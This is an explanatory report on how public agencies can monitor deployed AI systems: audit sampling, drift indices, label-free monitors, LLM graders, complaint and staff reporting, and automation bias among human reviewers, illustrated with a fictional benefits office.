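The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA, 2026), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reports that the department has since assured it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That is compatible with the figure of 2.27, because other facts about a claim can differ by nationality. The department found the disparity by counting who was flagged, and reading the list of inputs would not have revealed it.

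### Choosing which cases to check

Random checks turn up few invalid claims, so a manager with a fixed number of caseworkers will be tempted to spend all their time on suspicious ones. Tax authorities face a similar problem. They want to recover money, which favours auditing the riskiest returns, but they also want to know how much tax people underpay overall. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) compares ways for the US tax authority to choose returns and finds that auditing only the riskiest ones gives a biased estimate of total underpayment. Setting aside even 10 percent of audits for a random sample could cut that bias by a factor of more than 2.5. An agency can therefore catch fraud and measure its errors at the same time, but it has to protect the random share when someone wants quicker savings.

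*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) aims instead to keep the share of uncorrected mistakes under a set limit. If an agency doesn't know which decisions are risky and wants at most 5 percent of all decisions to be both wrong and unchecked, it must check a random 95 percent, which leaves little reason to automate. Selective auditing saves effort by directing people to decisions in which the system has low confidence. The selection is still partly random, which matters because a rule that never checked high-confidence decisions would miss the mistakes among them.

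An agency can also start with a small audit and use the results to decide where to check more records. *Who Is the Regression About?* proposes a pilot that checks both flagged and unflagged records, followed by a second wave of checks on whichever group the pilot results indicate. In one of the paper's tests, a pilot of 400 records found four misses, and the procedure returned no verdict. A pilot of 1,500 was enough to direct the second wave to the flagged records. On a set of LinkedIn job postings, the first 350 were enough to reach a verdict for one model. The right pilot size therefore varies, and a procedure has to be able to return "not enough data".

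Many agencies will already have checked cases that were not drawn at random. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) describes a way to reuse them, by adding new cases and leaving out some old ones until the set matches the population on chosen characteristics, such as a company's economic sector. This can save a lot of work, but it balances the set only on the chosen characteristics. If all the old cases were checked because the model flagged them, balancing by age and region will not show what the model missed.

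### Has the system drifted?

Correct answers arrive late, so agencies often monitor the system's inputs in the meantime. The fictional office could see the former warehouse workers' irregular wages on the day their claims came in, weeks before any investigator reported back.

A common measure of such drift is the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring. The analyst sorts cases into bins, for instance by income, and compares each bin's share of cases now (the actual share) with its share in a reference period (the expected share). The index is the sum over all bins of

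(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two sets of shares move apart.

Suppose that in spring 50 percent of claimants had one employer, 30 percent had none and 20 percent had several. By autumn the shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent. The first bin contributes (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50), or about 0.022. The second contributes nothing, and the third contributes (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.041. The index is the sum of these, about 0.063.

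By convention, an index value under 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means substantial change, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). For medical data, *Metric Hub* (2026) gives 0.2 as the upper level. Under either rule, the office would get no alert, even though the group with several employers, whom the model tends to flag wrongly, has grown by half. If that group grew only by drawing from people with one employer, it would have to reach about 33 percent of claimants before the index passed 0.1.

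These levels are rules of thumb that don't account for the number of cases. With ten bins and only 100 claims a month, chance alone would produce an index of around 0.09 on average, so a small office would get frequent false alarms. With 10,000 claims a month, chance would produce about 0.001, and a value of 0.05 would be strong evidence of a real change that analysts customarily ignore. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore works out standard errors for the index, so analysts can test whether a shift is larger than chance would explain. This is an improvement, but with very large caseloads the test will also detect trivial shifts.

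The index is also sensitive to small bins. A category that grows from 0.1 to 2 percent of claims adds 0.057 to the index, more than the group with several employers added when it grew from 20 to 30 percent. If a category appears in only one of the two periods, the index becomes infinite. An analyst can merge small bins to avoid this, but merging may hide the new kind of claimant she most needs to notice.

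The more serious limit is that input statistics cannot detect drift in the relation between inputs and correct answers. When Parliament changed how a partner's earnings count, a couple whose payslips had not changed got the same score as before, but the correct answer was now different. The population stability index for that month could still be zero. The only statistical remedy is to collect new correct answers. The office's lawyers know when a new law takes effect, so the office can schedule an audit sample for that month. It cannot do the same for changes in how fraudsters behave, because those come without notice.

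### Monitoring with few correct answers

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, treats the shortage of correct answers, or labels, as one of the main themes of research in the field.

Some methods estimate the error rate from the model's own confidence. If a model gives 1,000 claims an 80 percent probability of fraud, and its probabilities have been accurate in the past, then about 800 should be fraudulent and about 200 should be false alarms. An analyst can make this estimate before any investigator reports back. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on monitoring risk decisions through stand-in measures, draws on several such methods. They work as long as the probabilities stay accurate, which the agency also wants to check.

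Another approach measures disagreement between models. Many different models can fit the old data about equally well, and they will mostly agree on familiar cases. If they begin to disagree much more about new cases, the old data is probably not enough to determine the right answers, and the deployed model's answers may be unreliable. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses this idea to build a monitor called D3M. It is designed to raise an alarm when a shift in the data makes the model worse but not when the shift is harmless, a distinction the population stability index cannot make. D3M did this usefully on image and health data, and it has statistical guarantees under certain assumptions. However, its detection rate varied more between runs, so it needs careful tuning.

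No method of this kind can detect a change that does not affect the inputs. If the law changes but the same claims arrive and the model gives them the same scores, the data will look the same as before. An agency can sensibly use these monitors to decide when to bring forward an audit sample, but they should not replace the sample.

### Baselines, thresholds and false alarms

A measurement means little until someone has decided what is normal and how much deviation to accept. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that both decisions are often missing. NIST advises organisations to define acceptable limits for errors and to plan what to do when a system exceeds them.

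The fictional benefits office could set its first baseline from its ordinary spring months, when 200 of 600 flags, or 33 percent, turned out to be fraud. With 600 flags a month, chance alone would keep that share between about 30 and 37 percent in 19 months out of 20. In autumn, 200 of 750 flags were fraud, or 27 percent, which is clearly below that range. A chart of the monthly share would have shown the drop, which none of the forty caseworkers could notice because each saw only four extra claims.

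Keeping that baseline fixed helps the office notice a slow decline. If the share falls by one point a month and the office compares each month only with the one before, every change looks normal, and the share can fall six points in six months without setting off an alarm. A fall below the baseline doesn't prove that the model has got worse. If fewer people commit fraud, a smaller share of flags will be right even when the model performs as before. After an alarm, the office can draw a sample to find out whether the model has got worse.

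The more measures an office tests, the more false alarms it gets. Suppose the office tests 50 independent measures every week (error rates by region, drift by income band and so on), and each has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. That gives an average of 2.5 false alarms a week, or 130 a year, and the chance of a week without any is under 8 percent. After a month or two the analyst will be closing alarms unread, including any that point to a real problem.

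The office could require two alarms in a row before anyone acts. If the weeks are independent, each measure then has a 0.25 percent chance of a false double alarm in any two consecutive weeks, and all 50 together produce about one every eight weeks. But the office will learn of real problems at least a week later and miss some brief ones. It can also check fewer measures each week. A payment stopped in error does more harm than a slight shift in the age of claimants, so the office could set a sensitive alarm for the first and put the second in a quarterly report.

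Staff may also start trying to improve the measure rather than the system. Practitioners at the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. If managers reward a high share of correct flags, the easiest response is to raise the threshold from 70 to 90, so that the model flags only the most blatant cases. False alarms then fall, but misses rise among the claims that nobody opens. An office that regularly audits a random sample of claims would at least see this happening.

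### Systems that produce text

The benefits office can check a fraud score once the facts are known. If it uses a language model to summarise claimants' letters, it has no single correct answer to compare with, because the same letter may have several good summaries and many subtly misleading ones. The office must therefore decide what counts as an error before it can measure how often the system makes one.

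Expert scoring is the most direct method. Two or more caseworkers separately score a random sample of letters and summaries, then compare the results. How far they agree depends heavily on what they are asked. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study based on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three annotators agreed on which of three set-ups worked best. But when they rated the answers' comprehensiveness from 1 to 5, their agreement was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of AI systems on German law, graders agreed most on dimensions with structured criteria and least on presentation. The benefits office would therefore do better to ask "Does the summary give the correct date on which the job ended?" than "How good is this summary?"

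A second method is to keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun them on a schedule. The office might store 200 old letters, have experts list the facts each summary must contain, and run the set every Monday. Because the letters stay the same, a lasting change in the results must come from the system, for example because a supplier has replaced the model. A small change, such as from 180 correct summaries one week to 176 the next, could be ordinary variation in the system's outputs, so it helps to run each letter several times and look at which results changed. The set also becomes outdated, since it contains no letters from the warehouse workers and some of its answers became wrong when the law changed.

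Experts are expensive, so many teams use a second language model as a grader. How well this works seems to depend on the task. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems' memory, the grader only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference answer. It agreed with human labels in 92.67 percent of 300 cases.

Law is closer to what a benefits office does, and the results there are mixed. In *BenGER*, the grading model's average score was within 0.01 points of the average from human reviewers who did not know who had written the answers. Two of the models also passed a test of whether they could replace a randomly chosen reviewer on answers written by people, although there were only five reviewers. The graders did worse on answers written by AI systems. Their correlation with human scores for whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 to 0.62, and one model that had passed against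 a single expert's scores failed completely. This is a problem for monitoring because all of a deployed system's answers come from AI.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found only fair agreement between grading models and a legal expert on whether passages from a judgment justified its outcome, but it used just 30 documents, so the result is only suggestive. The study of human rights cases found that three grading models agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09), yet each correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The annotators' disagreement must explain some of that weakness, since no grader can closely match an average of three scores that barely agree. Even so, agreement among grading models is not a reliable sign that they are right, because they may share the same biases.

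*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with norms of research integrity, used a procedure that an agency could copy. Its two grading models agreed on 96.3 percent of more than 20,000 responses. The researchers still had three people label 1,000 responses by the same rules, 200 for each way of phrasing the request, and compared the models' grades with the majority label. Pairs of people agreed in 90.5 to 93.2 percent of cases. Agreement was lowest, for both people and models, on requests that hid their purpose, a difference that would not be visible in an overall average.

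Even a good grader can give a badly wrong error rate when errors are rare. Suppose 300 of 10,000 summaries are misleading, and the grader rejects 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the good ones. It will reject 240 misleading summaries and 485 good ones, 725 in all, and report an error rate of 7.25 percent when the true rate is 3 percent. The office can correct this figure if it knows the grader's own error rates from a sample that people have checked. It subtracts 5 percent from 7.25 percent and divides the result by 0.75, the difference between 80 percent and 5 percent, to get 3 percent.

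Those error rates apply only to the version of the grader that was tested. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) sets out tests for eight grading models. These include whether a verdict flips when the two answers being compared swap places, whether a grader favours longer answers, and whether several graders make the same mistakes. If they do, using a panel of them adds little. If the benefits office switches to a new grader in June and the measured error rate falls in July, the summaries may not have improved. Before switching, the office should have both graders score the same batch of summaries that people have already checked.

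## How do harms outside the system's own records come to light?

A system's logs cover only the cases it processed, so they leave out people who never became a case and whatever staff later did with an output. In the fictional benefits office, the log has no entry for eligible people who decided not to apply. If the language model gets a date wrong in a summary and a caseworker pastes the summary into an appeal file, the log includes the summary but not its later use. It also won't show that caseworkers have stopped phoning employers because the summaries look complete. The office learns of these problems only if someone reports them or staff look for them.

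### Complaints and appeals

When a tribunal overturns a decision, the agency learns the correct answer without paying an investigator. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that challenges to decisions can reveal systematic errors as well as correct individual cases. Their recommendations followed a workshop of US officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates. They want agencies to monitor the volume and nature of challenges, because a high rate may mean that a system needs to be redesigned or withdrawn. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* adds that this can save money in the long run.

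What the challenges are about is probably more useful than how many there are. According to Landau and colleagues, a decision can go wrong because the training data is biased, the software doesn't reflect the law, the person's own data is wrong, or an official misreads the recommendation. A probabilistic system will also make some errors even when everyone does everything right. If the office records why each decision was overturned, thirty appeals about misread payslips point to a fault in the payslip reader, and thirty about a partner's earnings point to a rule that nobody updated.

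A low number of appeals is hard to interpret because people cannot contest an automated decision they don't know about. Landau and colleagues therefore treat notice as a precondition for contesting one. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes further barriers. A claimant may get an explanation but no evidence to check it against, have evidence but nowhere to present it, or face reviewers who have no clear criteria for when she should win. These barriers reduce appeals without reducing errors, so an office might receive fewer appeals just because it made its decision letters vaguer.

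A White House memorandum, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to offer appeals for high-impact AI, but an agency can still make complaining easier or harder. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems. The institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the ways to complain, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or delayed and made small concessions. The researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so the study cannot show how common these responses are. An agency can also settle the complaints it receives but keep using the method that caused them, as happened in Robodebt.

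### When one group complains five times as often

Suppose the benefits office serves two districts of equal size, Northside and Southside, and in an ordinary month the model wrongly holds up 200 payments in each. People in Northside know whom to call, but many in Southside work shifts or worry that complaining will count against them.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
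| Honest payments held up | 200 | 200 |
| Share of those affected who complain | 25% | 5% |
| Complaints | 50 | 10 |

A manager who sees only the last row will conclude that the model treats Northside five times as badly as Southside. If she assigns staff in proportion to complaints, Northside gets 83 percent of the help. Even if the harm in Southside doubled to 400 held payments, Southside would have only 20 complaints, compared with Northside's 50.

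In this case the office can correct the mistake, because its caseworkers cleared the 400 payments and it can count how many of the people affected complained. Dividing each district's complaints by its complaint rate gives 200 for each district. For harms that leave no record, such as a letter nobody could understand, the office could use the same five-to-one ratio. That would be a guess, since people may be more willing to complain about money than about letters, and that difference may vary between the two districts.

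Differences of this kind also occur in practice. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, analysed over 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and over 900,000 to two Chicago departments. The cities did not know when each tree fell or how many fallen trees went unreported, so the researchers used duplicate reports. The first report shows that a problem exists, and how quickly others follow shows how readily people there report problems.

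Suppose the waits between the first report of each fallen tree and its inspection add up to 48 days. If residents send 24 further reports during those waits, the rate is 0.5 a day, and a newly fallen tree waits two days on average for its first report. In a neighbourhood that sends only 8 over the same total time, the average wait is six days. Liu and colleagues found that some neighbourhoods report three times as quickly as others, even for similar problems. In New York, richer areas and those with more graduates and more white residents tended to report faster. The researchers checked their estimates using data from storms, because they knew roughly when those trees had fallen.

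The method works only when several people can see the same problem, and usually only one person sees a held payment. The benefits office could therefore use it for a broken online form but not for a single wrong score.

Uncorrected complaint data can also distort other systems. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), on sorting complaints in New York, warns that a fairness measure based on complaint volume reflects differences in who reports. It is better to use the data to decide which places without reports to inspect. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) found, in tests on census tracts without reports, that a model which allowed for different reporting rates could direct inspections accurately and fairly.

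### Reports from staff

Staff see more cases than any claimant does, but few of them send feedback. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied a US hospital system where doctors could comment on notes that an AI tool had drafted from their appointments. Over 16 months, 470 doctors used the tool in 50,123 appointments and left 467 comments. The largest group of safety-related comments (72) concerned medication, including wrong names and doses.

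As Dai and colleagues acknowledge, the comments show that the problems exist but not how common they are. The 467 comments therefore should not be read as an error rate of about 1 percent. One doctor wrote 151 comments, while 415 of the doctors wrote none. A group of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to come from a single specialist, so it does not show that the tool is especially bad in that field. Doctors can also fix a note without telling anyone.

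Somebody then has to investigate each comment. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) linked 107 comments from about three months to investigation records and sorted them by outcome. Some led to a repair, such as new instructions for the tool to separate past from current medication orders. Others came from a misunderstanding, as when a clinician expected the tool to fill in a field automatically but it needed a manual trigger. Counting every comment as an error would overstate the problem, but the misunderstandings still matter because the next user may not notice that a field is empty.

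Caseworkers may not report a fault if it would embarrass the manager who championed the system. An anonymous channel helps, but the benefits office then can't ask a reporter which claim she meant, or tell whether twenty messages came from twenty people. New York's parks department gave Liu and colleagues anonymised caller details so they could remove repeat reports by the same person. The benefits office could similarly give each reporter a random code. It could then ask her questions and recognise repeat reports without learning her name, although in a team of four her colleagues might still guess who she is.

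### Pooling reports about one system

Public AI incident databases help people learn what has gone wrong elsewhere, and Pi and colleagues drew some of their cases from one. But these databases mostly collect news events about any AI system, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. One entry, for example, concerns police in New Orleans who used banned facial-recognition software. Adding up such entries reveals little about how a particular fraud model behaves, and a cleaner's late payment will rarely make the news.

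Dai and colleagues propose that people affected by a specific AI system report their experiences to an administrator, who pools the reports over time and acts when they show a pattern. The supplier, the agency or an outside body could be the administrator. A supplier can repair the system directly but may prefer to ignore bad news. An outside body can apply pressure but cannot change the system, and it often runs out of money. Dai and colleagues know of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

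Dai and colleagues support the case for pooling reports with two US databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must answer each one. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. By contrast, officials use the vaccine reporting system VAERS to look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate the pattern.

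#### How pooled reports reveal a harmed group

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for finding groups that suffer more harm than others. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system. If the first is at least β times the second, and the group reports harm at most *b* times as readily as the average person, then

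the group's risk of harm ÷ the average risk ≥ β / *b*.

Northside has 50 percent of the claims and 83 percent of the complaints, so β is 1.67. Its residents complain about 25 percent of wrongly held payments, against 15 percent across both districts, so *b* is also 1.67. Dividing β by *b* gives 1, which correctly shows no extra harm. If the office had assumed that no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as average, it would have concluded that Northside suffers at least a third more harm than average. The test depends on an assumption about *b* that the office cannot confirm from the reports alone. The test also won't flag Southside unless the model wrongly holds more than five times as many payments there as in Northside, because only then would Southside's share of the complaints exceed its share of the claims.

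Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who ran an ordinary test after each one would eventually get a false alarm. One version of the method avoids this by imagining a gambler for each group, who starts with one dollar and bets repeatedly that the next report will come from that group. If the group is not over-represented beyond the chosen β, she should not expect to gain money, so a large fortune is evidence of over-representation beyond β. With 29 groups and a 10 percent limit on the overall chance of a false alarm, the method raises an alarm when any gambler's fortune reaches 290 dollars (29 divided by 0.1).

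The researchers ran the test on actual VAERS reports of myocarditis, a heart inflammation, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set at 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk. The researchers had the benefit of hindsight, because they already knew to search for myocarditis.

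They also tried it on 2019 mortgage data from three large US lenders, to find groups that lenders often refused despite healthy finances. No reporting channel existed, so they simulated who would have complained. With β at 1.2, the first alarm came after 403 to 638 reports on average, depending on who was assumed to complain. The first group flagged had in fact been refused this way about 1.7 times as often as average. With β at 1.8, the test needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports. A faster but less strict test did worse under one unfavourable reporting pattern, where the groups it flagged first were on average only 5 percent worse off than average.

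These are good results for a large system, but the benefits office receives 60 complaints a month and would need seven to eleven months to collect 403 to 638. It could test fewer groups, but then it might leave out the one being harmed.

### Looking for harm that nobody reports

The office can follow a sample of outputs into later decisions. It might draw 50 summaries at random and check where each ended up, including appeal files and letters to claimants. If a wrong date in a summary led to a refusal, the office would find both the error and its effect. It can't follow text that a caseworker retypes or remembers in a meeting, so tracing will understate how far an error has spread.

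To find people missing from its data, the office needs a figure from another source. If a survey suggests that 1,000 former warehouse workers are eligible and only 600 have claimed, the office can look into why the other 400 haven't. They may have found new jobs, or heard about the delay and decided not to claim. CSIRO also advises teams to watch for new user groups that the system may treat differently. The former warehouse workers were such a group in the fictional office.

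Interviews can show why someone did not apply, and a day spent watching caseworkers can show that they no longer phone employers. Neither gives a reliable count, because 20 interviews are too few to estimate a rate and people may work more carefully while someone is watching. But the office can use the findings to decide what to count next. For example, once an observer has noticed that the phone calls stopped, the office can compare call records from before and after the launch.

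### The UK toolkit for "hidden" risks

Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) is a practical guide to harms of this sort. The UK government's communications service developed it while introducing Assist, a generative AI tool that it began piloting in November 2023 and that more than 200 government organisations have since used. The toolkit calls risks hidden when they remain out of sight until they turn into an obvious problem. Criterion 135 of the Australian technical standard also deals with unintended consequences, but the British toolkit is mainly about how staff and organisations behave. It has six categories:

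| Category | Example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Quality assurance | Staff have no time to check outputs and use wrong ones |
| Task-tool mismatch | People use the tool for a task it does badly |
| Perceptions, emotions and signalling | Staff take the roll-out as a sign that their jobs are at risk |
| Workflow and organisational challenges | The tool takes over the easy tasks and leaves people with only the exhausting ones |
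| Ethics | The tool repeats an existing bias faster and more widely |
| Human connection and technological overreliance | A chatbot replaces someone whom vulnerable callers needed |

There were few past cases to learn from, so the team began with thought experiments. In one, an employee called Marco loses his routine tasks to automation. He expects to get more done, but the routine tasks had been a rest from harder work, and he ends up tired and less productive. In another, an analyst under time pressure copies an AI tool's text into a briefing, and colleagues cite its errors before anyone checks the text.

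Marco is invented, and the toolkit has no measurements showing that AI has tired out government staff in this way. The evidence from Assist is about how people used the tool. The team surveyed and interviewed users and read random samples of anonymised prompts. It learned that many early users were summarising documents and drafting communications plans, and could then ask whether Assist did those tasks well. The prompts don't show what people did with the answers, and they don't cover staff who avoided the tool, though the team also did research with people who used it little or not at all.

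From this material and a series of workshops, the team listed over 100 possible risks and cut them to 33, ranking them by how likely and how severe it expected them to be. It acknowledges that likelihood and severity are hard to judge, and it revised the list as it learned more. The categories are a sensible list of places to look, but the team does not report how many of the 33 risks occurred, so the ranking doesn't show which harms are most common.

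Government Communications tells teams to find a measure for each priority risk, using data they already have where possible. For Assist, the measures included login rates, survey questions about use and attitudes, and data on whether some groups of staff were taking up the tool less. Each team member looks after one category, and the team meets for 45 minutes every fortnight to discuss risks and read out comments from users. An agency could test the Marco scenario by asking staff about fatigue before and after a launch. It would also need to ask a similar team without the tool, since people get tired for many other reasons.

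### Who does the work of reporting?

All these channels give extra work to the people the system has already harmed, which is a serious objection to them. The cleaner whose payment the office held up must now fill in a form so that the office can improve its model. Landau and colleagues note that appeals already involve burdensome paperwork and time away from work or caring duties, that many people cannot afford a lawyer, and that free legal services have little capacity. The burden also makes the evidence less representative, because the people with the least time will report least.

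Dai, Raji and colleagues accept that burdensome reporting could result in too few reports, and they suggest letting people report during or right after each interaction with the system. They also argue that people deserve to have their concerns heard, so removing the channel to spare them the effort would not be kind. Organisations can also do some of the work of raising concerns. In the cases studied by Pi and colleagues, public-interest groups coordinated related complaints, brought class actions and went to regulators, sometimes about harms too diffuse for any one person to prove.

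Government should keep some of this work itself. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), based on interviews with civil servants who work with AI in a large European city, concludes that direct participation by residents has limits and that cities need to build up their own capacity to respond. If one successful appeal shows that the payslip reader mistakes weekly pay for monthly pay, the benefits office can search its files for every payslip in that format and correct the other claims without waiting for anyone to complain. This works only for people who are in the files, so the office still has to pay someone to go and ask those who never applied.

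## Can the people assigned to check an AI system notice its errors?

A person can look at a wrong output without noticing the error. At the fictional benefits office, the payslip reader fills in each claimant's monthly earnings, and a caseworker confirms or corrects the figure. A cleaner's payslip shows 400 for one week, and the reader enters 400 for the month. Many claimants earn that little in a month, so the figure looks plausible. To find the mistake, the caseworker would have to do the work the office bought the payslip reader to avoid, by opening the payslip, noticing that it covers one week and working out the monthly amount (about 1,730).

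Other errors leave little or no trace in the file. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment reviews in the main US food-benefit programme, assumes that an AI checker can detect data-entry mistakes but not income from a job the applicant never disclosed, because the documents would rarely show any sign of it. A caseworker with the same documents would also struggle to detect that income.

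*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, points out that oversight also depends on which outputs reach a reviewer. If the office sent caseworkers only the payslips that the software found hard to read, nobody would check the clearly printed 400.

### Why people overlook errors

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias can occur because people miss the signs of an error or because they believe that the machine knows better than they do. The report also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they already thought well of AI. So if a caseworker can confirm a figure with one click but has to fill in a form to change it, the office should expect fewer corrections.

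People also become less vigilant when errors are rare. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes this in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) as a well-documented problem for people who supervise machines. If forty caseworkers share 10,000 payslips a month, each checks 250. When 1 percent of the figures are wrong, each caseworker comes across two or three errors a month. When 0.1 percent are wrong, she comes across one every four months, and by then she may have stopped opening the payslips. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* notes that overseers therefore find it harder to detect a system's errors as the system improves.

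Too many false alarms can do similar damage, a problem known as alert fatigue. Each caseworker in the fictional office gets about 19 fraud flags a month in autumn, and 14 of them concern honest people. After half a year of clearing honest claimants, a caseworker may clear a fraudulent one out of habit.

Over time, people can lose the skill they need to check the system. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The EDPS gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disengaged and the pilots, who had relied on automation and lacked training for the situation, could not fly the plane safely by hand. Similarly, a caseworker hired after the system's launch may never have worked out anyone's earnings from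 a payslip. But one plane crash can't show how fast that skill fades in an office, and there is little evidence on benefits staff.

### Time, authority and the cost of disagreeing

Someone who suspects an error may still let it pass. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could override the result. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

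Disagreeing with a system can also mean more paperwork than agreeing with it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined the public register entry for Avola, a tool that recommends decisions on benefits. The entry stressed that caseworkers have the final say. A study participant from a civil society organisation objected that it left out the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, and they might have to justify each departure from the tool's recommendation in a report to quality-assurance staff. This was an informed worry rather than an observation of caseworkers at work, but an agency could easily check it by timing how long it takes to accept a recommendation and how long it takes to reject one.

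A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it from blame. The economist Alex Albright used a natural experiment in which US bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed what judges did even when the predictions of risk stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes the consequences of a mistake less serious for the judge, who can share the blame for it. A caseworker is in much the same position, because she can blame the payslip reader if she confirms a wrong figure but is solely responsible if she changes a correct one.

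### What happens when the advice is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises their results: inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of cases correctly when the AI was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 percent correctly, so on average even they misjudged six or seven of the 12 cases with wrong suggestions.

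Some of that gap comes from the help people got from correct suggestions, so it is larger than the harm done by the wrong ones. But these were trained people doing a task from their own profession, so the result is hard to dismiss as a laboratory artefact.

Many other experiments are easier to dismiss. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. In all four of the others, experts did work that fitted their jobs. The studies that found the bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. The sample is small, but it suggests that caseworkers who have to face the claimant may check more carefully than online workers do.

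*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test, closer to administrative work, that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people, presented as applicants, and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals chose without AI recommendations. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a model that used both and strongly favoured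 men.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. They didn't follow either very closely, choosing the applicant with the higher grade only about 55 percent of the time even when the grades were two steps apart. Still, both models changed the outcome. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women, but this preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one.

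The researchers had warned participants that relying on the second model might lead them to discriminate, so they had the information they needed to notice the problem. They may have gone along with the discriminatory model because it was also more accurate (about 92 percent against 85 percent) and they earned money for good picks. In follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An agency that tells caseworkers to watch for unfair outputs but rewards them for speed should probably expect them to go along with unfair outputs too.

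### The bail study and its misquoted 90 percent

Government Communications says in its toolkit on hidden risks that 90 percent of human overrides of bail recommendations "introduced more bias rather than reduced it", citing *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). This misstates the finding, because the 90 percent refers to judges, not overrides, and the study measured accuracy, not bias.

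Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of its release recommendations and 54 percent of its detention recommendations, or 18 percent overall.

To see whether the overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Some of those 80 had been in jail, with no chance to misbehave, so their outcomes were missing. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so the researchers could estimate those outcomes from similar defendants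 whom more lenient judges had released.

By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. An estimated 69 percent did worse than they would have by picking defendants at random, with a margin of error from about 41 to 97 percent.

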